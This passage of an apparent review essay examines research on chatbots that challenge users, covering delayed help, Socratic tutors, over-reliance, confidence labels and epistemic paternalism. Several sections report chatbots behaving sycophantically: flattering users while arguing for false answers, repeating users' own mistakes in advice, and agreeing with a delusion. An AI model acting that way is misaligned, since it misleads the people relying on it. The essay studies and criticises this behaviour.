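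Su and colleagues suggest that the early effort helped later because people who had worked out a position already understood the sources. This is plausible, and we would expect more mistakes if people had simply been rushing. But the passages covered the same sources as the essays, four summaries about the working week. Only a test with new sources could show whether people had also become better at judging evidence.

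It is also hard to tell which part of the design helped. More than half of the people who unlocked the writing mode never used it, so the guided-learning mode may account for much of the benefit. The comparison with the copied delay is less reliable than the others, because Su and colleagues recruited that group later and a timer fault locked 14 of its 94 members out of the writing mode. A possible drawback is that people who had to commit to a position first included fewer counterclaims in their essays than people with immediate help. In Zhi and colleagues' experiment, late help made essays less one-sided than no help did, so thinking first may work best when the chatbot then presents the other side.

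### Questions and critical comments

A chatbot that withholds an answer can ask a question instead, as educational software did before ChatGPT became common. *It makes you think* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Gavriel Salomon in which a computer periodically asked students questions, such as what kind of image they had formed from a text. The students' reading comprehension improved, and the improvement lasted. This is useful evidence that questions can have a lasting benefit, though reading comprehension is a narrower skill than deciding whether an argument is sound.

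In 2023, Danry and colleagues tested AI explanations phrased as questions. An AI using this method would ask the woman with the savings, "If a share has risen for five years, does it follow that it will rise in the sixth?" rather than tell her that a five-year rise doesn't show that a share will keep rising. People judged the logic of statements more accurately when the AI's explanations were phrased as questions. They could see the questions as they judged, so the result is about performance with help.

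Drosos and colleagues tried critical comments, which they call provocations, on adults doing office work, putting into practice Sarkar's earlier proposal that AI should provoke as well as assist. They gave 24 people a spreadsheet tool for drawing up shortlists, such as a list of job applicants to interview. The AI suggested factors for ranking the candidates. For one group, it added a comment of at most two sentences to each factor, pointing out a risk, a bias or an alternative. For example, if it suggested ranking applicants by years of experience, it might add that this could disadvantage people who had taken time off to care for children.

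These comments criticise the AI's own suggestion, so the user has no opinion to defend and need not feel attacked. They can also appear beside the suggestion while she decides whether to accept it. Drosos and colleagues concluded from participants' behaviour and accounts that the comments could make people think critically and reflect on how they were working. This depended on how urgent and important the task was, how much the person knew about it, whether the comment suggested something she could do, and whether she felt responsible for the result.

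With 24 people and mainly qualitative evidence, the study can show that provocations sometimes work and suggest how. It can't show how often they work, whether the shortlists were better, or whether anyone would notice a biased ranking without a comment beside it. In a smaller related experiment, *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) showed writers how closely their text resembled an AI's suggestion. The four students who tried the display seemed to become more aware of what they were reusing. They might have been right to reuse it, so awareness alone doesn't show better judgement.

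### Teaching people to recognise fallacies

Unlike a comment on one shortlist, a lesson about a type of bad argument could help wherever that argument turns up, which makes it closer to the benefit described in the fourth premise. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, built LFTutor to teach such lessons. It mainly uses Socratic questioning, asking students for their reasons and assumptions until they can see the flaw themselves.

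LFTutor divides an argument into three parts, following the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. The claim is what the person asserts, the grounds are the evidence for it, and the warrant is the assumption that connects them. In the savings example, the claim is that the shares will rise, the grounds are the five good years, and the warrant is that a company with such a record will continue it. The mistake is in the warrant, which could go unmentioned even when the claim and grounds are stated openly.

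At each turn, the tutor looks for what is missing and chooses one response. If the student asks what is wrong, it explains. If she has given no evidence, it asks for some, and if her assumption is unclear or unsupported, it challenges the assumption. It argues against her directly only when she has given a complete argument with a clear flaw. A second model checks that the reply does what the tutor chose, and the system keeps a list of the points in dispute so that neither side repeats itself.

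Shi and colleagues first tested LFTutor on simulated students. GPT-4o played people who defended fallacious statements from American presidential debates, and another model graded a thousand conversations with each tutor. Asking a model to act as an educator was evidently not enough to stop it from giving in to the student. With only that instruction, GPT-4o as a tutor kept to its position in 8.7 per cent of conversations. When the researchers also warned it about the usual failings of such tutors, it did so in 48.1 per cent. LFTutor did so in 87.9 per cent.

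Twenty people then argued with both LFTutor and the simple version. They rated LFTutor as more helpful for understanding fallacies, at 4.15 out of 5 compared with 3.35. The evaluation did not test whether they could spot a fallacy in a new speech afterwards.

Unlike an ordinary chatbot, the tutor also never had to work out whether the student was right, because the researchers supplied statements that contained fallacies. That makes its firmness easy to defend. But somebody who practises only on bad arguments might start seeing fallacies everywhere, so a test of the training should include sound arguments too.

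### Arguing with simulated colleagues

The best evidence that a skill can remain without the chatbot comes from an experiment on reading research papers. In *LLM-based In-situ Thought Exchanges for Critical Paper Reading*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) wanted to give junior researchers the discussion they would have with colleagues who had read the same paper. They recruited 46 students with little or no training in critical reading.

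Each student took a test, read six papers over two weeks, and took a second test on a new paper. During the two weeks, they answered questions about why the researchers had done something or how well it had worked. One group then got a response from a simulated researcher in another field, who assessed the answer and offered a different one. A second group got responses from three simulated researchers in different fields. The third group got only a standard reminder to review and improve their answers. All the students then revised their answers.

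Four doctoral students marked the answers to both tests without knowing which test each answer came from. Their criteria included the use of evidence, the treatment of assumptions and the conclusions. Scores rose significantly among students who had talked to simulated researchers, by about 1.2 standard deviations with one researcher and 1.3 with three. Students who had the standard reminder did not improve significantly overall, although they got better at explaining the issue.

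This is a large effect, and it comes from outside assessment rather than the students' own opinions. The students took the first test before they met the simulated researchers, and the second test followed the same procedure, so they presumably took it without the simulated researchers' help. This is therefore one of the few results in which criticism from a chatbot seems to have improved later unaided work more than practice without it did.

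The study is also small, with 15 or 16 students in each group. The second test came within three days of the training, and all the papers were about AI or chatbots, so some of the gain may have come from familiarity with the subject. The comparison group got no feedback on the content of its answers. We therefore can't tell whether the criticism mattered or whether any informed response would have done as well. The alternative answers might have been enough, since students could have treated them as examples. A better comparison would give one group an informed response that neither praised nor criticised, as a neutral chatbot would.

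Adding critics seems to have led to more complaints without clearly improving scores. Four of the 15 students with three simulated researchers called the feedback nitpicking or formulaic. One said that every response began with "Yes, but", even after a thorough answer, and had lost confidence in giving a complete answer on the first attempt. None of the students with a single simulated researcher complained of nitpicking, although it had the same feedback instructions. Hearing from three critics at once that an answer is incomplete probably feels like criticism of the person who gave it. If the answer was in fact complete, the loss of confidence was also unwarranted.

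### Who gains least

Delaying a chatbot's help may harm people in a hurry. In Zhi and colleagues' experiment, participants who had 10 minutes and got the chatbot only at the end wrote the weakest essays, and more than a third of them said they could not use it effectively. A system that made the woman with the savings write out her reasons before it would help might benefit her if she had a free afternoon, but leave her worse off if she had to answer an offer within the hour.

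People with strong opinions also did worse in Yu and colleagues' study, whichever tool they used. They gave fewer new arguments and weaker reasons than people who were undecided or had milder views. Yu and colleagues described this pattern but did not test it as a hypothesis. People with strong opinions may have found fewer new arguments partly because someone who cares about a subject has often heard most of them already, but that would not explain the weaker reasons. If the pattern is real, the people a challenging chatbot is most meant to reach are among those who learn least from looking into a question.

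Among chatbot users in the same study, those who rated themselves less open to being wrong scored higher than those who rated themselves more open. We might expect the opposite, and the difference could easily be chance, but it suggests that a designer shouldn't rely on a humility questionnaire to decide whom to challenge.

In the Engage-to-Unlock group, 9 of 107 people never wrote both a position and an argument, so they never got the writing help. They may not have wanted it, or they may have been stuck and needed it, and the rule would treat both cases the same way.

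Most of the adults in these studies were also well educated. Nearly all of Su and colleagues' participants had a degree, as did more than four-fifths of those in Yu and colleagues' study. Fang and colleagues studied only university students. People with less schooling might gain more from being asked for reasons, because they have had less practice at giving them, or they might give up sooner. The main exception is the school experiment, where students who used the best tutor ended up doing about as well as they would have with ordinary practice.

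## Trust calibration: relying on the chatbot when it is right

A woman who has an hour to answer an offer may not have time to reason it through, and may have to decide whether to believe her chatbot. The fifth premise is that a chatbot that challenges people teaches them to make that decision well, following it when it is right and ignoring it when it is wrong. Better reasoning about shares would not be enough, because she could know that five good years don't predict a sixth and still not know which of the chatbot's claims about debts or taxes are false.

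### Less trust is not better trust

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and gets 70 right. On each question, a user either follows its advice or gives the other answer.

| | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Rejects right advice | Rejects wrong advice | Questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows 90% of all advice | 63 | 27 | 7 | 3 | 66 |
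| Follows 60% of all advice | 42 | 18 | 28 | 12 | 54 |
| Follows 90% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice | 63 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 84 |

The first user gets 66 questions right. If she reads about chatbots' mistakes and becomes warier of everything this chatbot tells her, she does as badly as the second user, who gets 54, because she follows 9 fewer wrong answers but rejects 21 more right ones. The third user, who is wary mainly when the chatbot is wrong, gets 84.

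In general, if the chatbot is right in a share *q* of cases, and the user follows a share *r* of its right advice and a share *w* of its wrong advice, the share of questions she gets right is

$$A = q\,r + (1-q)(1-w)$$

If she can't tell right advice from wrong, *r* and *w* are equal. With *q* at 0.7, she then gets 4 fewer questions right out of 100 if she follows ten percentage points less of the advice, so she would do best to follow all of it and get 70 right. She can beat the chatbot's score only if *r* is larger than *w*. We can't tell whether *r* is larger by counting how much advice she follows, as the earlier example with ten answers showed.

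Researchers therefore have to count over-reliance and under-reliance separately, using a chatbot that is wrong in cases they know about. They usually tell it to give wrong answers or pick questions it gets wrong, and record how often people's answers match the chatbot's. A match does not always show reliance, since the person might have given the same answer alone. In a stricter method, which psychologists developed to study human advisers, researchers ask people for their own answers before showing them the chatbot's. Someone who then switches to the chatbot's wrong answer has over-relied, and someone who keeps a wrong answer after seeing the chatbot's right one has under-relied.

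### Advisers with good and bad records

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that used the stricter method. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. The questions were hard, and people got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

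The researchers told the adviser which answer to defend. In the first four conversations, its answer was always right, right half the time or never right, depending on the participant's group. It agreed with the participant in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth, it challenged the participant by defending a different answer, whatever the participant had said. The main result was how often participants switched to the adviser's answer in that conversation.

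The first three experiments used students at one American university as participants and GPT-4.5 as the adviser. Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second, and the third assigned this feedback at random. The fourth experiment recruited adults online, always gave feedback, and compared GPT-5 with human advisers.

| Share who switched in the last conversation | Always right before | Right half the time before | Never right before |
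|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: feedback, people unsure of their answer | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: no feedback, people unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: feedback, people sure and right | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3: no feedback, people sure and right | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| Experiment 4: feedback, people sure, AI adviser | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| Experiment 4: feedback, people sure, human adviser | 51% | 45% | not tested |

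(The figures for the third experiment leave out people who received only a one-line hint.)

When people received feedback, they relied more on advisers that had been right. Without it, they followed an adviser that had been wrong four times about as readily as one that had been right four times. The difference between 38 and 48 per cent was not statistically significant, so it does not show that people preferred the bad adviser.

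In the last conversation of the third experiment, 67 per cent of the people with a reliable adviser gave up a right answer for a wrong one. The researchers had chosen the question that each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 per cent on average, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer regardless of its record. People had learned how good the adviser had been so far, but not how to tell when it was wrong, which in Lee and See's terms is calibration without resolution. Their mistake was not unreasonable, because feedback had just shown them that the adviser was right four times out of four, while their own confident answers were right only twice.

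Feedback also did less to protect people who were unsure. In the first experiment, 61 per cent of them followed an adviser that had been wrong every time, while the researchers estimated that guessing alone would lead about 40 per cent to switch. The group relied on this adviser despite rating its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

In the early conversations of the third experiment, an adviser that disagreed with people who received no feedback persuaded them 81 per cent of the time when it was right and 48 per cent when it was wrong. But those who had resisted the false claims were no more cautious in the last conversation. They seem to have rejected individual claims without drawing any conclusion about the adviser.

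This is a problem for the woman with the savings, because if she buys the shares, she will wait at least a year for feedback, and that feedback will partly reflect luck. Jones and colleagues make the same point about financial and career advice, and add that many historical and personal questions never get a clear answer.

### Why people followed the AI

The fourth experiment also tested whether people treat human advice differently. Across all the conversations, people ended up with the AI's assigned answer 83 per cent of the time and the human's 65 per cent. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, the figures were 83 per cent for the AI and 50 per cent for the human. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in such systems starts high and is lost rather than gained. A good record made a significant difference only for the AI.

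These figures do not show that people prefer advice because it comes from a machine. The researchers did not tell participants whether their adviser was a person, although 94 per cent of those who talked to the AI guessed correctly. The human advisers were other participants, who had struggled with the same questions and wrote messages about a quarter as long. Some defended true answers with false reasons, such as that helium makes a balloon defy gravity. Being right might have made a physics teacher more persuasive than it made these advisers.

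The AI adviser was more persuasive when it was right, but mainly with people who had been confident in their own answers. The researchers pooled first and last conversations, where the adviser's record could not distort the comparison. The AI won people over in 81 per cent of disagreements when it defended the truth and in 71 per cent when it defended a falsehood. The estimated gap was about one percentage point for people who had been 50 per cent confident and 17 points for those who had been 90 per cent confident. Knowledge seems to protect people from false arguments, but that helps little when they are asking about a subject because they don't know it. High confidence was also a poor sign of knowledge, since 45 per cent of the answers people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong.

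Another language model labelled the 3,563 conversations for features such as mathematics, false statements and flattery. Flattery was the feature most closely associated with success. When the AI disagreed with someone and flattered her in its first message, the odds that she would switch were about two and a half times as high. The flattery came before she switched, so it could hardly have been a reward for switching. However, the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may have gone along with something else that persuaded people. Still, the result is a warning about chatbots that compliment users while challenging them, because a compliment may make users more likely to accept an objection without making the objection any sounder.

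People with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy effortful thought, were somewhat harder to persuade, but people who rated themselves as experts in the subject were not. The analysis did not show that those who enjoy effortful thought were better at telling true advice from false. Someone who is just harder to persuade of everything resembles the second user in the table of 100 questions.

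These experiments probably exaggerate some dangers. Participants had no financial reason to be right, and the adviser was allowed to make things up, whereas an ordinary chatbot's mistakes may come with weaker arguments. Five short conversations in one sitting are also weak evidence of what someone learns from a chatbot over several months.

### Warnings and delays

In 2021, in the best-known attempt to reduce over-reliance, Zana Buçinca and two colleagues tested the cognitive forcing functions mentioned earlier, including versions that made people wait for an AI's advice or ask for it. People over-relied less than they did when the AI only explained its advice. However, they least liked the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and people with a high need for cognition benefited most. We also need to know whether people still follow advice when it is right, because making them warier of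 all advice would also reduce over-reliance.

In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) studied science and technology learners who used a tutor that always expressed uncertainty. The learners adopted fewer of its incorrect answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. When a tutor sounds unsure about everything, its uncertainty doesn't help learners identify the wrong answers. A chatbot that always agrees has a similar problem, because users can't tell from its agreement which of their beliefs are true. The researchers suggest making the uncertainty signal more credible and keeping learners engaged when they stop using the chatbot.

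The researchers also tested a tutor that gave shorter replies. Learners became better at detecting errors that involved logical fallacies, but they did not consult other sources more. An advantage of shortening replies is that nobody needs to know in advance which ones are wrong.

A selective warning would be more useful than a constant one. Suppose the chatbot with 70 right answers out of 100 marks 40 answers as uncertain, and 20 of those are wrong. A user who accepts the 60 unmarked answers gets 50 of them right. If she looks up the 40 marked ones and gets 28 right, she gets 78 right in total. If the chatbot had marked all 100, she would have had to look up everything or ignore the warning.

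Such a warning helps only if it tracks errors, because people may respond to it whether or not it does. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American users of AI a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. Some of the answers were badly wrong, including one that gave a starting dose of the drug five times too high. Many screenshots signalled high or low confidence through a label, a percentage or a sentence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

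People rated the accuracy of answers on a five-point scale. Answers with a high-confidence signal averaged 3.77, and those with a low-confidence signal averaged 3.62. Correct and incorrect answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62. The signal was unrelated to whether an answer was correct, yet it affected ratings as much as correctness did, though both effects were small. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust.

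Participants only rated a screenshot, so the experiment measured trust but not reliance. Interviews with eight other people suggest how confidence labels might mislead. Some interpreted a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the proportion of the answer that was accurate. One assumed that a very confident chatbot had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. She might therefore check least when the chatbot is confident but wrong.

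### Advice that depends on the user's mistakes

All these designs treat the chatbot's reliability as something users have to discover, but users can also change it. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) asked 60 adults with little experience of chatbots to imagine survival emergencies and rank items by importance. Participants made a list alone, discussed it with GPT-4o and then made a final list. Those whose first lists were further from the experts' choices got worse advice. The more wrong items they started with, the more wrong items the chatbot recommended, and participants whose own errors were repeated in the advice made worse final lists.

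The researchers call this contextual sycophancy. A model may repeat an item simply because it appears in the conversation, without trying to please anyone. Some scenarios may also have been harder for both the people and the model, which would make their errors coincide even without any influence. But if the influence is real, a user cannot learn a single figure for how reliable the chatbot is, because it will be least reliable for the people who know least, who are also the least able to notice.

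Between the second and third tasks, everyone watched a video about AI that warned of sycophancy. One group then learned general tips for writing prompts. The other in effect learned to ask for a challenge by leaving their own assumptions out of their prompts, asking for critical evaluation and requesting evidence.

After the training, the chatbot was less likely to put this group's wrong items in the same positions as they had, with odds about a quarter of what the other group's results would predict. This made it look more independent, but it repeated as many of their wrong items as before, and their final lists did not improve. The fall in copying may also be overstated, because on a related measure the chatbot had copied this group's order more closely than the other group's before the training. The experiment was small and tested only one set of tips, so better tips might work.

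### An agent that gives no advice

A chatbot can also keep people from following bad advice by giving none. *Trust by Design* (Hassan, Aboromi and Unkelos-Shpigel, 2026) describes CASELy, a system that helps students reflect on emotional and social difficulties. A student first writes about a realistic situation at university. The system scores the response on five skills and suggests areas for improvement. It then asks Socratic questions, one at a time, based only on what she wrote. During this dialogue it does not offer advice or interpretation, and it ends with a summary in her own words.

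Hassan and colleagues claim that these limits produce calibrated trust. Their evidence comes from four software engineering students, three of whom had the dialogue. On a short user experience questionnaire with a scale from −3 to 3, those three scored 1.50 and the student without the dialogue scored 0. One student is too few to represent students without the dialogue, and the questionnaire didn't measure whether students relied on the system appropriately.

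The rest of the evidence comes from interviews. One student appreciated being left to decide, and another felt that the questions showed CASELy had really analysed her answers. Such comments can show why people find a design comfortable and may suggest what to test next. They can't show whether the students' trust was well calibrated, because nobody checked whether they trusted CASELy more when it was right than when it was wrong.

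Some of the comments even suggest the opposite. One student said that the bot "tells you that you think correctly" whether or not you do. Hassan and colleagues present this as a sign that CASELy avoids false confidence, but it sounds more like sycophancy. Another said that using the bot was like talking with someone real, which Hassan and colleagues interpret as recognising the system's limits.

It is also unclear what calibration would mean for the dialogue. If CASELy recommends nothing, the student has no right advice to follow or wrong advice to reject. She avoids over-reliance just as someone who never asks a chatbot anything does, but in the example with 100 questions she would also lose the 70 right answers. That trade-off may be worthwhile when she is thinking about her own feelings but not when she needs to know a dose.

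Researchers could still test whether students trust CASELy appropriately when it does make claims, since its scores and summary can be wrong. If the summary sometimes attributed to students things they had not written, researchers could count how often students accepted those errors and how often they objected to accurate summaries.

### Reasoning and warmth as cues

Many chatbots now display reasoning steps before they answer. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues argue that this encourages people to defer to the chatbot. A chatbot that writes "upon reconsidering the evidence, I revise that assumption" sounds like a person thinking carefully. But the displayed steps do not always match the process that produced the answer, and users often see only a summary written by a smaller model.

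They argue that seeing the chatbot as something like a mind makes it seem capable of judgement, and that seeing it as a superior mind gives people a reason to defer to it. They cite evidence that even random explanations can raise trust, though they do not claim to have shown that visible reasoning increases deference. They conclude that developers and teachers should discourage people from asking models for their reasons.

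That conclusion is too strong, because reasons can support an answer even if they don't show how the model reached it. If the chatbot says that many companies collapsed after five good years, the woman can check this and use it, even if the model didn't "think of" those companies before answering.

Jones and colleagues' third experiment offers some evidence for both sides. They compared the effect of a conversation with that of a hint that gave only the answer, such as "The correct answer is: A". In the early rounds without feedback, people who disagreed with a hint accepted it 25 per cent of the time when it was true and 32 per cent when it was false. In conversation, they accepted 81 per cent of true answers and 48 per cent of false ones. Arguments made people more willing to accept false answers, as Lack and colleagues would expect, but increased their acceptance of true answers much more.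 These comparisons were exploratory and used questions that people felt sure about, and ordinary arguments may work differently from a display of the model's own reasoning.

A warm tone is easier to separate from the content of an answer. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was right on three of them. One version of the chatbot gave neutral answers, and the other gave the same answers with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!". People could also search the web or ask another AI, and a browser extension recorded which sites they visited.

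When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people agreed with it were about twice as high with the warm version as with the neutral one. They were also nearly twice as high when it was right, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth may therefore make people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it is right or wrong. It had no significant effect on the number of questions people got right. People rated even the neutral chatbot as somewhat warm, at 4.78 out of 7.

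People who generally trusted chatbots did better when this one was right and worse when it was wrong, so their trust made no clear difference overall. Those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected its answer more often, which helped them when it was wrong and hurt them when it was right. People more familiar with AI terms and tools did better when the chatbot was wrong and not significantly worse when it was right, which is closer to what calibration requires.

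Access to a search engine did not solve the problem. 82 people visited non-AI websites for all six questions, and 63 never did for any of them. Whether someone checked an answer depended on the person and hardly at all on whether the answer was right. People who visited more of these websites were no more accurate, while those who consulted another AI were more accurate. Common web sources mislead on these questions, so this is not a general reason to prefer a second chatbot to a search. But it suggests that telling people to check more is not enough if they check the wrong answers or use the wrong sources.

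### Whether a challenge reveals the chatbot's own errors

When a chatbot tells the woman she is wrong, it draws her attention to her own belief. To learn about the chatbot as well, she needs some independent idea of who is right. Suppose she thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be reliable, answering 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, or useless, answering at random. It then contradicts something she believes.

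| Her chance of being right | Chance that the chatbot is reliable, after it disagrees |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 48% |
| 80% | 34% |
| 95% | 22% |

If a user has excellent grounds for her belief, the chatbot's disagreement is strong evidence against it, because a reliable chatbot would seldom contradict her, but she learns nothing about the chatbot if she was guessing. The participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues were close to guessing, since even their most confident answers were right only about 55 per cent of the time. They could learn very little about the adviser from its disagreement, so it is unsurprising that they needed feedback.

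The researchers also removed another clue to an adviser's quality by making every adviser agree with people exactly half the time. Outside the laboratory, seeing whether a chatbot usually agrees with what they know well can help users tell a good one from a bad one, so they might calibrate their trust better on familiar subjects than these experiments suggest. They lose this clue if the chatbot is sycophantic or if its designers have told it to object to everything.

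Good challenges can also make the problem worse. In the third experiment, the reliable adviser corrected participants on two questions they had confidently got wrong, then told them that a right answer was wrong. Among those who had received confirmation that the earlier corrections were right, 67 per cent accepted the false one, compared with 38 per cent of those who had received no confirmation. The confirmed corrections gave people good reason to trust the adviser in general, but no way to recognise when they shouldn't. This is the over-reliance that the fifth premise has to rule out.

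The woman can learn more about the chatbot's reliability from the content of an objection than from the fact that it disagreed. If the chatbot says that her company owes 40 million, she can check the figure against the company's accounts. An error would be some evidence that it handles such figures poorly, though not necessarily that its tax advice is poor. A question such as "What would you do if the shares lost half their value?" contains no claim for her to check. It may be the best reply for improving her reasoning without helping her judge how reliable the chatbot is.

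To learn where a chatbot goes wrong, people probably need to practise judging its claims and then be told whether they were right. Some designs direct criticism at the AI's output instead of the user's ideas, as Drosos and colleagues did with the comments they added to a spreadsheet. *Beyond the Perfect Assistant* (2026) describes AlgoGPT, a programming tutor with a mode in which the student gives instructions and the tutor deliberately writes code with subtle mistakes or incomplete logic for her to find. Finding them gives her practice at reviewing code that looks competent. Whether this helps with the chatbot's real errors depends on how closely the planted mistakes resemble them, and on whether she also learns to leave correct code alone.

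## Respect, consent and what users prefer

A student who looks for a tutor's deliberate mistakes has usually agreed to the exercise. Most people who bring a chatbot a plan or a worry haven't asked for criticism and may not want it. The sixth premise is that challenging users respects them as knowers and that users accept being challenged, and either claim could be true without the other.

### When doubting someone is an injustice

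In *Testimonial Injustice*, Fricker (2007) uses the title phrase for discounting a speaker's word out of prejudice. In one example, from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge Sherwood rightly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé, Dickie. Dickie's father answers, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." He misses the truth about his son, and even if he means to be kind, he wrongs Marge by treating her as unable to know it.

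Fricker counts undeserved doubt as an injustice only when it comes from prejudice. She imagines an ethicist who finds a man's name listed under medical sciences, takes him for a doctor and gives too little weight to his views on moral philosophy, when in fact he is an ethicist too. This is a mistake but not an injustice, because no prejudice was involved, and Fricker would say the same if the mistake had come from a careless web search.

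A chatbot that wrongly corrects a user has not necessarily done her a testimonial injustice. It would come closer to doing so if it contradicted her more readily because she wrote in dialect or mentioned that she was a cleaner. Software may not hold prejudices as people do, but it can reproduce those in its training text. Researchers could check for this by sending a chatbot the same claim from different fictional users and comparing how often it corrects each one.

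The main objection is that Fricker's definition covers too much. Maitra (2010), in *The Nature of Epistemic Injustice*, describes Zara, who deletes an online article because its writer supports the Tea Party, a conservative American movement she knows little about. The writer is trustworthy. Zara's action fits the definition, but Maitra thinks she does him no wrong, because she doesn't owe every stranger on the internet a fair hearing. A juror does owe a witness a fair hearing, and Dickie's father owes one to Marge, who is almost family. How much the speaker has at stake may matter too.

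Although a chatbot is not a juror or a relative, a company that offers it as an adviser invites people to explain themselves to it, often when their health or savings are at stake. If that creates a duty to give users a fair hearing, the duty falls on the company. Maitra adds that jurors who ignored a witness out of laziness would still wrong him. By the same reasoning, giving a user a stock warning regardless of what she has written could fail her even without prejudice.

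### Correcting people for their own good

Paternalism means limiting people's choices without their consent for their own good, and epistemic paternalism does so to improve their beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman opened the debate in 1991 with cases such as judges who keep evidence from a jury because it might mislead them. In *Epistemic Paternalism*, Ahlstrom-Vij defends a general policy of interfering with people's inquiries, arguing that we cannot rely on ourselves to improve our own beliefs.

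Whether a challenge is paternalistic depends largely on what counts as interference. Jackson, in *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, suggests that interference must be intentional and significant, and that consulting someone is not enough to avoid paternalism if one then ignores her answer. She describes a scale that runs from a neighbour volunteering unrequested facts, through leaving out selected facts, to lies and threats. If the woman with the savings asks whether her plan is good, a critical answer isn't paternalistic. An unrequested warning is at the mild end of the scale. A chatbot interferes more if it withholds its help until she has written out her reasons, or if it argues against her without revealing that it would have argued against any plan.

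Bullock argues in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good* that neither of the two obvious reasons for imposing better beliefs on people succeeds. If better beliefs matter because they make people's lives go better, epistemic paternalism is just ordinary paternalism, and it would sometimes favour making people's beliefs worse. Placebos can relieve pain by deceiving patients, and an inflated opinion of oneself may protect against depression. By this reasoning, some users should get a flattering chatbot. If better beliefs are instead valuable for their own sake, it is hard to see why that justifies forcing them on a competent adult. A patient who doesn't want to know her diagnosis would be better informed if her doctor told her anyway, but that hardly shows that the doctor is entitled to tell her.

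Bullock's objection is weaker against a warning about the shares, which could both correct the woman's belief and save her money. As Jackson explains, Ahlstrom-Vij requires that epistemic and non-epistemic reasons both permit the interference. Bullock could reply that the financial benefit, not the epistemic one, then justifies the warning. That seems right, but a designer doesn't need a special epistemic justification for the warning as well.

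Joshi (2025), in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, raises the more practical problem that changing one of a person's beliefs can distort their reasoning elsewhere, because beliefs depend on each other. The woman might learn to ignore five years of rising share prices and then ignore five years of rising debts too, even though the debts matter. Joshi concludes that a justified paternalist needs an exceptionally strong epistemic position, and a chatbot that knows a user from one conversation will seldom have it.

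### A nurse and her patient

A nurse tells a chatbot that a patient is getting worse, although his temperature, pulse and blood pressure are normal. She has looked after him for a week, and today he has stopped joking and left his lunch uneaten. The chatbot replies that normal readings mean he is stable.

A correction could improve her position if she had a general fact wrong, such as the normal range for a pulse. But here the chatbot answers her observation with a generalisation, much as Dickie's father did, and it has never seen the patient. If she defers, she gives up evidence that the chatbot lacks and the doctor may never hear. She also gets less recognition, because the chatbot treats what she noticed as no evidence at all.

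If the chatbot agreed and told her to trust her instincts, it would recognise her as a knower but add nothing to her evidence. She might also be wrong, since the patient may only have slept badly. Asking her what has changed since yesterday would probably support both parts of her standing best. She would have to separate what she saw from what she inferred, and would then have something specific to tell the doctor.

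If the chatbot has a serious reason to disagree with a clinician, it should give that reason even if she hasn't asked. This need not be paternalistic, because the purpose would be to protect the patient rather than the clinician.

### A person and her own feelings

Another user describes three quarrels with her sister in a week, then writes that she isn't angry, only tired. The chatbot tells her that she is angry. It may be right, since people can be mistaken about their own feelings, but it has only her words to go on, while she remembers the quarrels. If she believes it, she may replace an accurate description of herself with a guess. The chatbot also overrides her judgment about her own feelings, which she has the strongest claim to know.

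By agreeing, the chatbot respects that claim, but it gives her no new evidence and may lead her to stop thinking about a question she was still working out. If it instead asks what she notices when her sister rings, she can look for evidence that only she has and decide for herself what it means.

A chatbot can disagree more freely when a user's statement about her feelings also includes a claim about something else. If she says of her sister, "I feel that she hates me," the chatbot can accept that she is hurt and still question whether her sister hates her. If she called herself furious an hour ago, it can also point that out and ask which description is right. This would be criticism, but it would rely on her own account of her feelings rather than overrule it.

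### A man and a delusion

A man is convinced that his neighbours are sending him messages through the street lights. Every evening he tells a chatbot which lights flickered, and it agrees that the pattern is remarkable. If he counts each reply as independent confirmation, he is worse placed to judge whether his belief is true. He may feel recognised, especially if everyone else has stopped listening. But the chatbot would have called any pattern remarkable, so it has not responded to his reasons.

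A chatbot can also do harm here by asking a question such as "What do the messages mean?", which assumes that there are messages. If it instead asks "Do the lights also flicker when you're away?", it treats him as someone who can test a belief, and his answer might count against that belief.

The chatbot could also correct him by saying that street lights flicker when a lamp or its wiring is failing. This gives him another explanation and a reason to weigh, so it can also express recognition. It may not change his mind, since psychiatrists define delusions partly by their resistance to contrary evidence. Chatbots have argued many people out of conspiracy theories, but those people were survey participants, and the results may not apply to someone who is ill.

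Bullock distinguishes hard paternalism, which interferes with competent people, from soft paternalism, which interferes with people judged unable to make decisions about their own inquiries. Soft paternalism is easier to defend, but the man's illness doesn't entitle the chatbot to override him, because a chatbot can't diagnose anyone from a few messages. A woman who says her former husband is tracking her phone may be right. If the chatbot treated her as ill, it would repeat the wrong that Dickie's father did to Marge, and might keep her from getting help.

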